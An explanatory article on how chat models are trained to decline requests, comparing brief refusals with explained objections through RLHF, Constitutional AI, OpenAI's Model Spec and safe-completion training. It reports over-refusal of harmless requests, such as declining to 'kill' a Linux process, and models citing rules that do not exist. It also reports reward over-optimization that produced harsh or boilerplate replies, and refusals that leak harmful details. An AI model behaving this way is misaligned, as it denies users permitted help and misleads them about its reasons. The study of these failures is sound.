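# Brief refusal and explained objection: two norms for how an AI model should decline a request

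## How a model learns to decline, and the parts of a refusal

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, such as those for instructions for making a weapon or help with a fraud. A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. The companies that train these models must decide when a model should refuse and how. Two norms compete over how it should refuse. The norm of brief refusal is that a model should decline in a sentence or so and give little or no reason. The norm of explained objection is that it should say what it objects to in the request and why. OpenAI's early public guidance, the Model Spec, favoured brief refusal. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted an assistant that "should always engage and explain why it refuses such requests".

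The choice between a brief refusal and an explained objection affects users' trust in the model and the labels from which models learn, because raters comparing two replies react to the wording of a refusal as well as to the decision behind it. It may also affect leakage, which is how much dangerous information a refusal gives away, since explaining what is wrong with a request can teach the reader something.

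### From example replies to reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict what text comes next. At that stage, the model is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Meta model that had received only this training. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the name and then continued with fragments of unrelated web text.

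Two further rounds of training turn the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example requests paired with good replies, so that it learns to produce similar replies. If some of the examples are refusals, the model also learns to refuse, and it picks up the stock phrases those refusals contain.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and it uses raters' comparisons of replies instead of example replies for the model to copy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and well-documented version at Anthropic. Paid online workers held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. Workers with ordinary tasks picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers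 then counted as the less preferred one. Each choice is a preference label, and the first batch held about 44,000 labels for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. The labels were noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The rater can also be a model that follows written principles, which is called AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, and says that, as a rule of thumb, human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels.

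Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The assistant then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In this basic procedure, the assistant refuses a request because refusals scored higher than other replies to similar requests during training, not because anyone wrote a rule telling it to refuse.

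### From preferences to scores

To get from choices to numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. Give reply A the score $r_A$ and reply B the score $r_B$. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Turned round, the formula converts a share of preferences $p$ into a difference in score:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

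Suppose 100 raters compare a brief refusal with an explained objection to the same request, and 75 prefer the explanation. The corresponding gap between the two reward scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and odds of ten to one give about 2.30. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to minimize the total penalty across all labels. The penalty for each label is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model had assigned to the rater's choice. If the model already scores the explanation 1.10 higher, the penalty is 0.29 when a rater prefers the explanation and 1.39 when a rater prefers the brief refusal.

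The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding five points to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The model therefore has no fixed standard for a good refusal, and what it learns about refusals depends on the replies that raters compared them with.

Elo scores, familiar from chess, express the same idea in other units. *The Token Games* (2026), a contest in which language models set each other puzzles, explains that a lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons and a lead of 400 to about 91%. One point of reward-model score equals about 174 Elo points, so the 75-to-25 split above is a lead of roughly 191 Elo points. Researchers tend to use Elo to compare whole models and the reward-model score to train them.

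Bai and colleagues checked whether the score gaps matched the workers' real choices. They matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels. A reward model also trained on harm labels was slightly under-confident. In both cases, the scores became less reliable as training pushed replies towards the top of the range.

A simpler limit is that a preference label records which response was chosen but not why. If the chosen refusal was longer and more polite and gave a reason, the label counts in favor of all three traits, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of other comparisons which of them mattered.

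### False refusal

Training of this kind can cause false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, often ones that only sound dangerous. Lambert recalls a well-known case from 2023 in which a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model declined on the grounds that it is wrong to harm processes "or any other living being". Such cases have become less common as developers have narrowed the range of harms they train against and gained better control of the result.

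Human labels alone can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model on human labels and found that it refused every harmless request in their test set. They traced this to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only a third of the harmless requests had a refusal among the low-ranked replies, so the safety data contained three examples of a good refusal for every bad one. The reward model ended up scoring needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though the safety data made up just 1% of all the comparisons. The researchers corrected the data by replacing a poor reply to each harmless request with one of about fifty stock refusals, labelled as a low-ranked reply.

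### The parts of a refusal

The main parts of a refusal are the statement that the model will not help, the reason, the judgement of the user or the request, and the alternative offered. Many older refusals also open with an apology. Any of these parts can appear without the others.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, counted how often each appears. They gave 16 models 200 harmful prompts each and had another model code the 3,200 replies, after checking its coding against human judgement. About 77% of the replies declined. Of these, 70% gave a reason that appealed to harm, law or ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. The model offered to help with something else in 55% of refusals and supplied a safer substitute in 39%. Practice has changed quickly. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the set, gave no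 reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026.

The kind of reason a refusal gives matters as much as whether it gives one. "I'm not able to do that" attributes the obstacle to the model, "my guidelines don't allow it" attributes it to the company, and "That would invade your neighbour's privacy" attributes it to the request. Only the last is an objection in the sense of the second norm. It is also close to a judgement. Mu and colleagues call language "judgmental" only if it criticises the request or the user's values, as in "That request is reprehensible." Li and colleagues use a broader category, negative stance, which includes wording that presents the requested act as harmful or illegal. A sober reason can count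 as disapproval under their coding, so their 70% figure may include refusals that don't scold the user.

Developers can reward each part of a refusal separately. Mu and colleagues had a model answer yes-or-no questions about each reply (does it apologise, does it state an inability to comply, is it judgmental) and added a weighted sum of the answers to the reward model's score. For requests that call for a firm refusal, their ideal was a brief apology and a statement of inability "without excess verbosity", so the reward encoded the norm of brief refusal. The method would work just as well for explained objection if developers added a question about whether the reply gives a reason and assigned it a positive weight.

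### One request, five replies

In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues use the example of a user who wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The table gives five responses to this request, following the types that Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) defined in *Let Them Down Easy!* for a study of users' reactions.

| Type of reply | Example | Parts present |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Statement |
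| Refusal with a reason | "I won't help with that, because using someone's network without permission invades their privacy and may be illegal." | Statement, reason |
| Redirection | "I can't help you get into that network, but if you need to get online, you could ask your neighbour for a guest password or use your phone as a hotspot." | Statement, alternative |
| Partial help | "Home networks rely on a password and encryption. Weak passwords and outdated router software are the usual reasons they turn out to be insecure." | General information only |
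| Full compliance | "Sure. An app called VeryEasyHack will log you in." (The app is an invention of the paper's.) | None |

A bare refusal is the shortest form of brief refusal and gives no reason. Partial help differs from the other replies that withhold something because, as Zheng and colleagues define it, the reply looks cooperative and never mentions that anything is missing. A model could also give the same general information and say that it is leaving out the rest.

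None of the five quite matches the reply that the Constitutional AI method produces in the paper's own example. The model calls the break-in an invasion of privacy, warns of legal trouble and adds "I strongly advise against it". It gives a reason and some advice but never states that it will not help, so the user has to infer the refusal.

### Why word count does not separate the norms

The two norms differ in more than length. "I won't help with that, because it's your neighbour's private network" names the objection in eleven words, so it satisfies the norm of explained objection and very nearly satisfies the norm of brief refusal. A model could also spend a paragraph apologising, citing its guidelines and offering to help with other things, and satisfy neither norm, because the reply would be long without telling the user what was wrong with the request.

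Measures of refusal sometimes combine length, reason and tone in a single score. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a model judge a severity scale from 1 to 5. A direct answer scores 1, a clear refusal with minimal explanation scores 3, a refusal that cites policy and may over-explain scores 4, and one that moralises or scolds scores 5. The scale works well enough for catching needless refusals of harmless requests, but it has no obvious place for a civil refusal that explains a specific objection at some length.

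*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests the effect of each part separately. Kim and Kim split each of 256 refusals from a safety dataset into its stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and its reason, and trained small open models on different combinations, along with about a thousand ordinary examples. They tested the models on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one such test set, a version of Llama trained on the statement and reason together answered 39% of the questions. The version trained on the statement alone answered 48%, and the version trained on the reason alone answered 71%. The reason-only model was only slightly less safe. It complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test and 6% in another, while the model trained on the full refusals complied with 2% in both.

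So the longest training replies gave the worst results, those one sentence shorter gave the best, and the shortest fell in between. Order also mattered. When Kim and Kim moved the stock statement from the start of the refusal to the end, changing little else and keeping the length nearly the same, the share of harmless questions answered rose from 39% to 60%. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and were trained on example replies without reinforcement learning. Larger systems may respond differently.

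## Constitutional AI and the case for explaining an objection

In December 2022, nearly four years before Kim and Kim's experiment, Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train an assistant to turn down harmful requests and say why. The method is named after its "constitution", a short list of written principles that replaces human labels about harm.

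### What was wrong with the earlier assistant

Bai and colleagues hoped to improve on the assistant from the human-feedback project they had described in April of the same year. It often refused controversial questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable request it could keep giving such replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues call all of these replies "evasive". That term is too broad, because it fits a reply that changes the subject but not "I can't answer that", which openly declines and is therefore a brief refusal. An argument against dodging questions doesn't automatically count against declining them briefly.

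Models learned to use stock phrases because "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on a prompt meant to provoke harm, and a model only had to recognise harmful requests to learn when to say it. Helping people well is harder to learn. At one early stage, training had also produced models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had emphasised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little, and they partly fixed the imbalance by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

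The researchers already had a better kind of refusal in mind. A model could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, an ideal they nicknamed the "hostage negotiator". Models couldn't learn this from the existing data, because workers had picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. From those labels, models could learn what to avoid but almost nothing about how to write an excellent reply to a harmful request. In April the researchers planned to ask workers for the best reply instead, but by December they had a method that used no human harm labels.

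They also wanted AI systems to take over part of the work of supervising AI systems, and they wanted training goals that a person could read and could change without paying for new labels.

### How the method works

Training starts with a model that has learned only to be helpful and complies with many harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, which are messages designed to provoke a harmful reply. Workers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the other 140,335.

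After the model answered a prompt, the researchers instructed it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it in light of the criticism. They did this four times for each prompt, each time choosing at random from 16 prepared pairs of critique and revision instructions.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model first offers tips. The first critique objects that this is practical advice on committing a crime. The first revision calls stealing "unethical and against the law", advises against it and suggests food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique calls this answer "perfect", and the second revision barely changes it. The third critique recommends stronger discouragement, so the third revision adds "Please do not commit a crime." The fourth round evidently used the instruction about suitability for young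 children, because the model no longer mentions the law and explains that stealing is wrong and can hurt people. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which Bai and colleagues found to be typical. The later rounds mainly changed the tone, which became more scolding and then more like a talk to young children.

The researchers then trained a fresh model on all of the roughly 731,000 revisions and the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. The critique step clearly helped only smaller models, and larger ones did about as well without it. The researchers kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, although many were inaccurate.

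The next stage replaces the human rater. The newly trained model writes two replies to each red-team prompt. Another model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, both replies and one of 16 comparison principles, again chosen at random, and has to answer A or B. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The label that comes out is a probability. It depends on how likely the feedback model is to answer with each letter:

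$$p = \frac{P(\text{answer A})}{P(\text{answer A}) + P(\text{answer B})}$$

The reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. If $P$ is the reward model's own probability that A is the better reply, the penalty for one comparison is

$$-p \ln P - (1-p)\ln(1-P)$$

This is smallest when $P$ equals $p$. So if the feedback model assigns an 80% probability to A being less harmful, training on that label moves the difference between the two scores towards ln 4, or about 1.39.

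A single reward model learns from the 182,831 AI labels about harm and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human labels alone. In one variant, the feedback model writes out its reasoning step by step before it chooses.

### Where the reward for explaining comes from

Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". The cause is not obvious, because none of the 16 comparison principles mentions evasion or requires a refusal to include a reason. Most concern which reply is less harmful, more ethical or more polite, and a canned refusal can do well on all three. Three of the principles discourage objecting too much, with instructions to avoid replies that are "preachy", "accusatory" or "condemnatory". With principles drawn at random, one of those three would have applied to about 34,000 of the comparisons.

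A few principles weakly favour explanation instead. Three mention helpfulness, and two favour the reply that "answers the human" in a friendly or thoughtful manner. Another favours the reply with more "ethical and moral awareness", which is hard to show in a four-word refusal. One prefers the reply that sounds most like Martin Luther King or Gandhi, who both explained their objections publicly.

The revision instructions are a better candidate. Two of the 16 tell the model to point out or address harmful assumptions in the user's message. Over four independent draws, the chance of getting at least one of them is $1 - (14/16)^4$, or about 41%. The worked examples probably mattered more. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers gave it five examples of the full critique and revision process. Four of the five concern harm, and all four contain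 the instruction to "politely point out any harmful assumptions from the human". In one, a user wants to burn down a house for the insurance money, and the revised reply advises against it because arson is a serious crime. The model therefore had examples of explained objections to follow, whichever instruction was drawn.

This would also explain why the comparison principles could omit any mention of explanations. Both replies in each pair came from a model trained on the revisions, which were rarely evasive. Both replies usually explained something, so the feedback model would seldom have had to choose between an explanation and a canned refusal.

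The human helpfulness labels are another possible source. They reward engaging with ordinary questions, and a reward model may carry that preference over to harmful ones. A result from Mu and colleagues at OpenAI hints at this. When they asked a model trained only on helpfulness data how to make a bomb, it declined, referred to people's safety and offered to help with something else. But helpfulness labels can't fully explain the behavior, since Anthropic's earlier, evasive assistant had learned from them too. That assistant had also learned from human harm labels, which rewarded canned refusals. The most likely explanation is that Constitutional AI removed that reward and started from a model that already explained itself. Bai and colleagues could have separated these two causes by starting from the same model and bringing back the human harm labels, but they didn't run that experiment.

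In the variant with written reasoning, explaining earned some direct credit. The researchers gave the feedback model six worked comparisons to imitate. In one, a user orders the assistant to adopt a Nazi persona, and the better reply, according to the sample reasoning, is the one that explains it can't change its behaviour in this way, because this sets clear expectations. In another, both replies give away dangerous information, but the one that at least calls the practice illegal counts as better, so a reply can get credit for objecting even when it also provides the information.

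### The argument for explaining

Bai and colleagues build their case on four premises, the first being that evasion is harmless but useless, as with an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know." This is true of such an assistant, but the norm of brief refusal doesn't call for one. An assistant that answers ordinary questions in full and refuses requests for help with bomb-making in one sentence is useful for nearly everything. The earlier assistant was unhelpful because it refused too much and then got stuck giving evasive answers. A long, reasoned refusal of a harmless question would have been just as useless to the person asking. Bai and colleagues concede in a footnote that evasion "could be a virtue" in some contexts.

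Another argument for explaining an objection is that it eases the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained to help will help with bad requests, and models trained to avoid harm become evasive about good ones. Bai and colleagues expected replies that engage with the user to fit better with helpfulness. Kim and Kim's experiment gives this some support, since their models answered more harmless questions when they were trained on reasons without the stock refusal.

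However, Mu and colleagues eased the same conflict with brief refusals. In their human evaluation, a model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of harmless requests. A comparison model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 85% of harmless requests. Both models had learned to refuse briefly, so the difference between them must come from the labels and how training used them, not from explaining. The conflict also remained within Constitutional AI, where the helpful model's answers scored higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness as it revised them.

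Bai and colleagues also argue that explaining makes a model's decisions visible. They pursued transparency in other ways too, by writing the training goals down as a readable list and by having a model reason in words during training. A company could do both and still train its assistant to refuse without explaining why. An explanation also makes a decision visible only if the stated reason is the one that produced the refusal, and the method doesn't check this. The reward model scores the text of the reply, so a plausible but false reason can score as high as the true one.

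The last premise concerns red-teaming, which developers would like to automate by having one model write attacks on another and training the second model on the results. Bai and colleagues feared that intensive training like this would produce a model that simply refuses to help, and they hoped that a model that engages could undergo much more of it. They proposed this as future work and did not test it. Developers can also prevent blanket refusal by mixing harmless requests into the training and penalising the model for refusing them. Mu and colleagues did this, using equal numbers of requests to answer and requests to refuse firmly.

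A model that engages with a request also has more room to go wrong. *Safe RLHF* (2023) includes an early model's reply to a question about murder weapons. The model declines, citing the potential for misuse, then describes what would suit the purpose, and then declines again. The first sentence alone would have been an explained objection and would have given no harmful information.

The 2022 argument therefore makes a much stronger case against refusing too often than for requiring a reason with each refusal. Its strongest support for giving reasons is Kim and Kim's result, which comes from outside the paper and concerns much smaller changes to training.

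### Overtraining and its remedies

When reinforcement learning went on too long, models trained to explain their objections became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model rejects the idea, calls it deeply harmful, and then tells the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

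Bai and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The reward model had presumably learned to favor replies that condemn harm and are kind to the user, and further training produced more and more of both. The comforting phrases closely resemble the therapy advice that the April models gave. Human labels had encouraged the therapy advice and AI labels the comforting phrases, so changing the rater didn't eliminate boilerplate, which even a model that always engages can produce.

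As one of several remedies, the researchers reworded some of the principles to discourage overreactive or accusatory replies, and this rewording produced the warnings against preaching. The only comparison principles that deal with how strongly to object are therefore meant to restrain the objection. The researchers also found that using 16 principles, instead of the same one for every label, made the reward model's scores more robust.

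The other remedies changed the labels. A hard label records only which response won, so $p$ is 1, and the reward model can always lower its penalty by widening the gap between the two scores. A soft label keeps the feedback model's actual probability, which sets a finite target for the gap. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in the basic method. They were harder to get in the variant with written reasoning, because the feedback model usually settles on one answer as it reasons, and its probabilities come out close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

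The formula shows why this might work. An 80% label sets a target gap of 1.39 between the two scores, while a 60% label sets one of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the feedback model prefers a harsh reply to a measured one, a clamped label gives the harsh reply only a small advantage, so the model being trained gains less reward for extreme replies during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues judged all of these remedies by reading the models' replies, so how much each one reduced the harshness is unknown.

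### The results and later written principles

In tests with models of 52 billion parameters, crowdworkers found the new assistants less harmful than the earlier one at a given level of helpfulness. Because Elo scores only compare models, they don't establish that the new assistants were harmless. The crowdworkers also had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were harmless, which favoured the new method. These 2022 results come from models far weaker than current ones and are now mainly valuable as a record of how a company first trained for this norm.

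The original goal of Bai and colleagues' work was an assistant that would "always" explain its refusals. In an April 2023 policy summary of the work, Anthropic claimed only that the models do so "in many cases", and added that the principles used in the research were not the ones it used for Claude. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that the method reduces helpfulness and that the model-written training data can make smaller models collapse, as happened with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

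Later researchers kept written principles but handled refusals differently. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tried to replace the long list with a single principle, that the model should do what is best for humanity. It worded this principle in nine ways, none of which concerns how to decline a request. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. Kundu and colleagues also skipped the critiques and revisions and began reinforcement learning from a partly trained helpful model. This could have shown whether the explanations had come from the revisions, but their tests measured helpfulness, harm and traits such as a stated desire for power. They acknowledge that so short a constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque model, and it also leaves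 open the smaller question of whether to explain a refusal.

Mu and colleagues objected to general principles for a similar reason. An instruction to choose the less harmful reply gives the rating model a lot of discretion, and a company may need to specify exactly which requests to refuse and in what style. Their own precise rules barred firm refusals from including any additional content, even an explanation. A reference to a policy, law or ethical code also counted against a reply. Under these rules, the helpful model's answer about the bomb, which gave a reason and offered other help, was a "Bad Judgy Refusal". Anthropic's researchers might well have considered it a good one. For users who talked about harming themselves, the rules required a gentler reply that acknowledged the person's feelings and encouraged them to seek help.

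Training on such rules had a large effect on style. A mid-sized model trained only to be helpful never produced the ideal firm refusal, while one trained with the rules did so 77% of the time.

Kim and Kim used written rules more narrowly, to remove details of the request from a refusal while keeping the reason. The rewritten reasons had to use phrases such as "this request" or "such an action" and could not hint at what the user had asked for. A refusal like this still gives a reason but does not name what the model objects to, so it meets only half of the norm of explained objection.

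In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles for Claude with a long document that explains the reasoning behind its guidance. Researchers still use the older style of constitution. The version that *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) adapts from Anthropic's early work says the assistant should give substantive help "rather than evading or replacing it with moral condemnation", a clause that the 2022 comparison principles lacked. The clause rules out evasion and lecturing, but it doesn't require the assistant to give a reason when it refuses.

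## Guidance that favours short refusals

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, in May 2024, about seventeen months after Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI. OpenAI planned to use the Model Spec to guide the researchers and raters who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, so training would probably come to reward the replies it listed as ideal.

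OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the draft, gives the example of a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. The ideal response is "I can't help with that." In a companion example, a user who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists common methods, and the same refusal is the wrong answer. OpenAI accepted that a thief could use the shopkeeper's question to get the list, but regarded that as misuse by a person, which its usage policies cover, rather than bad behaviour by the model.

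In a comment in the full draft, OpenAI said that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule the model was following, without guessing at the user's intent or making the user feel bad. In practice, citing a rule could sound preachy or accusatory, and models sometimes cited rules that didn't exist. For example, users had reported a model claiming that it wasn't allowed to draw fruit with human features. Because its models couldn't yet explain refusals reliably, OpenAI trained them to say "can't" and little else as a fallback, and admitted that it wasn't happy with the result.

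### From one sentence to safe completion

The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a rule titled "Refuse neutrally and succinctly". Under this rule, a refusal should typically be one sentence long, with only a brief apology and a brief statement of inability. This is close to the ideal firm refusal that Mu and colleagues had already trained models to produce. The sentence could name the subject, as in "I can't provide extremist content", but it could not be preachy or comment on the assistant itself. Under that last restriction, "Sorry" was acceptable but "unfortunately I can't" was not. As an exception, OpenAI preferred a fuller reply in some risky situations.

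The rule was only a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's levels of authority, and users and developers can override a guideline explicitly or implicitly. A developer building a tutoring app, for example, could have asked for refusals that give reasons. OpenAI also noted that it was still exploring different refusal styles, and it left the wording unchanged in the April version.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a switch to safe completion among the revisions of 12 September 2025. OpenAI expected the switch to make replies near its safety limits more helpful and transparent. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) titles the rule "When appropriate, be helpful when refusing". The assistant should typically explain briefly why it can't answer in full and then give as much safe help as it can. If a user explicitly states an illicit aim, the assistant should simply refuse, with a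 sentence such as "Sorry, I can't help with [X]". OpenAI had dropped the limit on length but kept the ban on preachiness for every case, in almost the same words as in February.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). GPT-5, however, was already using safe completion when it launched in August 2025, about a month before OpenAI changed the rule. OpenAI lists no further change in refusal style in its notes on later updates. The December 2025 update added guidance for teenage users, and the August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and clarity about what the assistant can do.

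OpenAI's examples don't separate safe completion from plain refusal as strictly as its rule suggests. A user who wants help building a bomb, and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosives, gets a one-sentence refusal. Another user admits to taunting a child at school for being gay and asks for new ideas. In the approved reply, the model declines, then offers to think of ways to get laughs without putting anyone down. Both users have stated a harmful aim. Perhaps OpenAI considers the taunting cruel but not illicit, or perhaps it sees no safe way to help someone trying to buy explosives.

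### What safe-completion training rewards

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the training behind the change. Earlier refusal training taught a model to judge from the request whether the user probably meant harm, and then either answer in full or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, because a biology student and a would-be poisoner may type the same question.

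Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. Example replies first teach the model to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then uses a reward that depends on both safety and helpfulness. The penalty for unsafe content grows with its severity, so an answer that is slightly too specific is penalised less than a set of working instructions. The model can earn reward for helpfulness by doing the task or by serving the user in some other way, such as suggesting a safer route.

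A simple reward of this kind would multiply a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. For a dual-use chemistry question, a full answer might score 0.1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, a bare refusal 1 and 0.1, and a general explanation without quantities 0.9 and 0.6. The products are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.54, so the general explanation earns by far the highest reward. A model trained only to refuse or comply would not be rewarded for writing it.

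The benefit depends on how likely the user is to be honest. Let $p$ be that probability, and suppose that a full answer does an honest user one unit of good but lets a malicious user do 20 units of harm. Answering in full is then better than refusing only if

$$p > 20(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 95%. Now suppose that partial help preserves 60% of the good and only 10% of the harm. It is better than refusing if

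$$0.6p > 2(1-p)$$

or when $p$ is above about 77%, and it remains better than a full answer until $p$ reaches about 98%. So on these invented figures, there is a wide range of requests for which refusing and complying are both mistakes. A user who announces a criminal aim pushes $p$ close to zero, where refusing is best, and this is the case for which OpenAI kept the plain refusal.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model. Models trained this way were safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and their remaining unsafe replies were less severe. They consistently did better than models trained to refuse in both human and automated evaluations. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than how it refuses.

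These results don't isolate the effect of giving a reason. Helpfulness rose because flat refusals were replaced with safe redirections and with partial answers that couldn't be used to cause harm. A reason earns reward only if the grader counts it as help. In principle, a model could score well by leaving out the dangerous part of an answer without saying so. OpenAI addresses this in the Spec with a separate instruction to explain why an answer is incomplete.

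*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes another method for producing a similar reply. It is meant to keep the model refusing the same requests while steering the wording of its refusals towards an explanation and a constructive alternative. This would suit a developer who is satisfied with which requests a model refuses but dislikes how it refuses them.

### Anthropic's rule on withheld reasons

Anthropic had moved away from wanting an assistant that always explains its refusals. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Claude may keep its reasons to itself when it declines all or part of a task, but it must be open about not helping. Anthropic compares this to being an open conscientious objector. It considers it dishonest for Claude to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best work. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but Claude should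 still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly swapped positions in their written guidance. OpenAI started with "I can't help with that" and now asks for a brief reason in most cases. Anthropic started with a model that always explained its refusals and now requires only that Claude admit it is declining. Anthropic's rule would allow a bare refusal of almost any request, while OpenAI's reserves bare refusals mainly for users who have stated an illicit aim. In practice, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon after the constitution, still explained the great majority of its refusals in the test by Li and colleagues.

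Anthropic's views also shifted in the years between. It publishes Claude's system prompts, the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own apps. In mid-2024, the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet told it to be open about declining a task and not to apologise. The February 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet told it not to explain why it was declining or what the request could lead to, because users find this preachy and annoying. Claude was to offer an alternative if it could and otherwise keep its reply to a sentence or two. Anthropic kept this instruction for the Claude 4 models in May and added that Claude should make clear at the start which parts of a task it wouldn't do.

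Anthropic then dropped the instruction to withhold reasons from the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and asked only that Claude keep a conversational tone when it declines. Both companies had told their models in February 2025 to refuse briefly and without reasons, and both withdrew that instruction in September. Neither has published a test showing that the short refusals worked badly, so the reason for the timing is unclear. OpenAI's change followed a new training method, and Anthropic may have found that its newer models no longer needed such a blunt instruction.

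### How well models followed the rule

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers follow published guidelines. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's Spec, including the one-sentence rule on refusals, had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one, and kept 20 prompts per statement. Three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each reply complied.

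Most models did poorly on the refusal rule, and only OpenAI's GPT models did well. GPT-4.1 kept its refusals short and free of judgemental language. Claude models often refused at length and added remarks that could read as judgemental, even though they complied better with OpenAI's Spec as a whole. In one case that Ahmed and colleagues describe, all three judges passed GPT-4.1 and failed both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

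Claude was not breaking its own developer's rules here. Ahmed and colleagues also tested each company's models against that company's guidelines, with one of the company's own models as the judge. Anthropic's models scored about 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. For Anthropic, they used the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, which did not limit refusals to one sentence.

The result also doesn't show how often Claude moralised, because OpenAI's rule combined length, tone and content. A polite three-sentence refusal broke the rule just as a moralising one did. The score is rough because it is based on only twenty prompts. If a model's true rate of compliance were 50%, chance alone would typically move its score by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The judges could also be very literal. On a different rule, they failed models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency,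 because OpenAI's wording called for a disclaimer and generic advice.

Anthropic told Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its system prompt to keep refusals to a sentence or two. That prompt applies in Anthropic's own apps but not when developers connect to the model directly, which is probably how Ahmed and colleagues tested it. The lengthy refusals they saw may be the habit that Anthropic wrote the instruction to suppress.

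In March 2026 OpenAI released its own set of tests covering as much of the Spec as possible. It reports broad improvement across successive models, and attributes a small part of the gain to testing older models against newer rules. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended habits.

### The case for brevity

One argument for brief refusals is that they save time. In the February Spec, OpenAI warns that uninformative text wastes users' time, since they have to wait for it and read it, and developers' money, since they generally pay by length. This is a good argument against padding, but a reason isn't necessarily padding. Sixteen extra words take about four seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If a reason that long saves an honest user a minute of failed rephrasing, it saves time overall as long as more than one in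 fifteen refused users benefits. The refusal rule was also an exception to OpenAI's advice for ordinary answers in the same document, which is to put the answer first and, when appropriate, follow it with a rationale.

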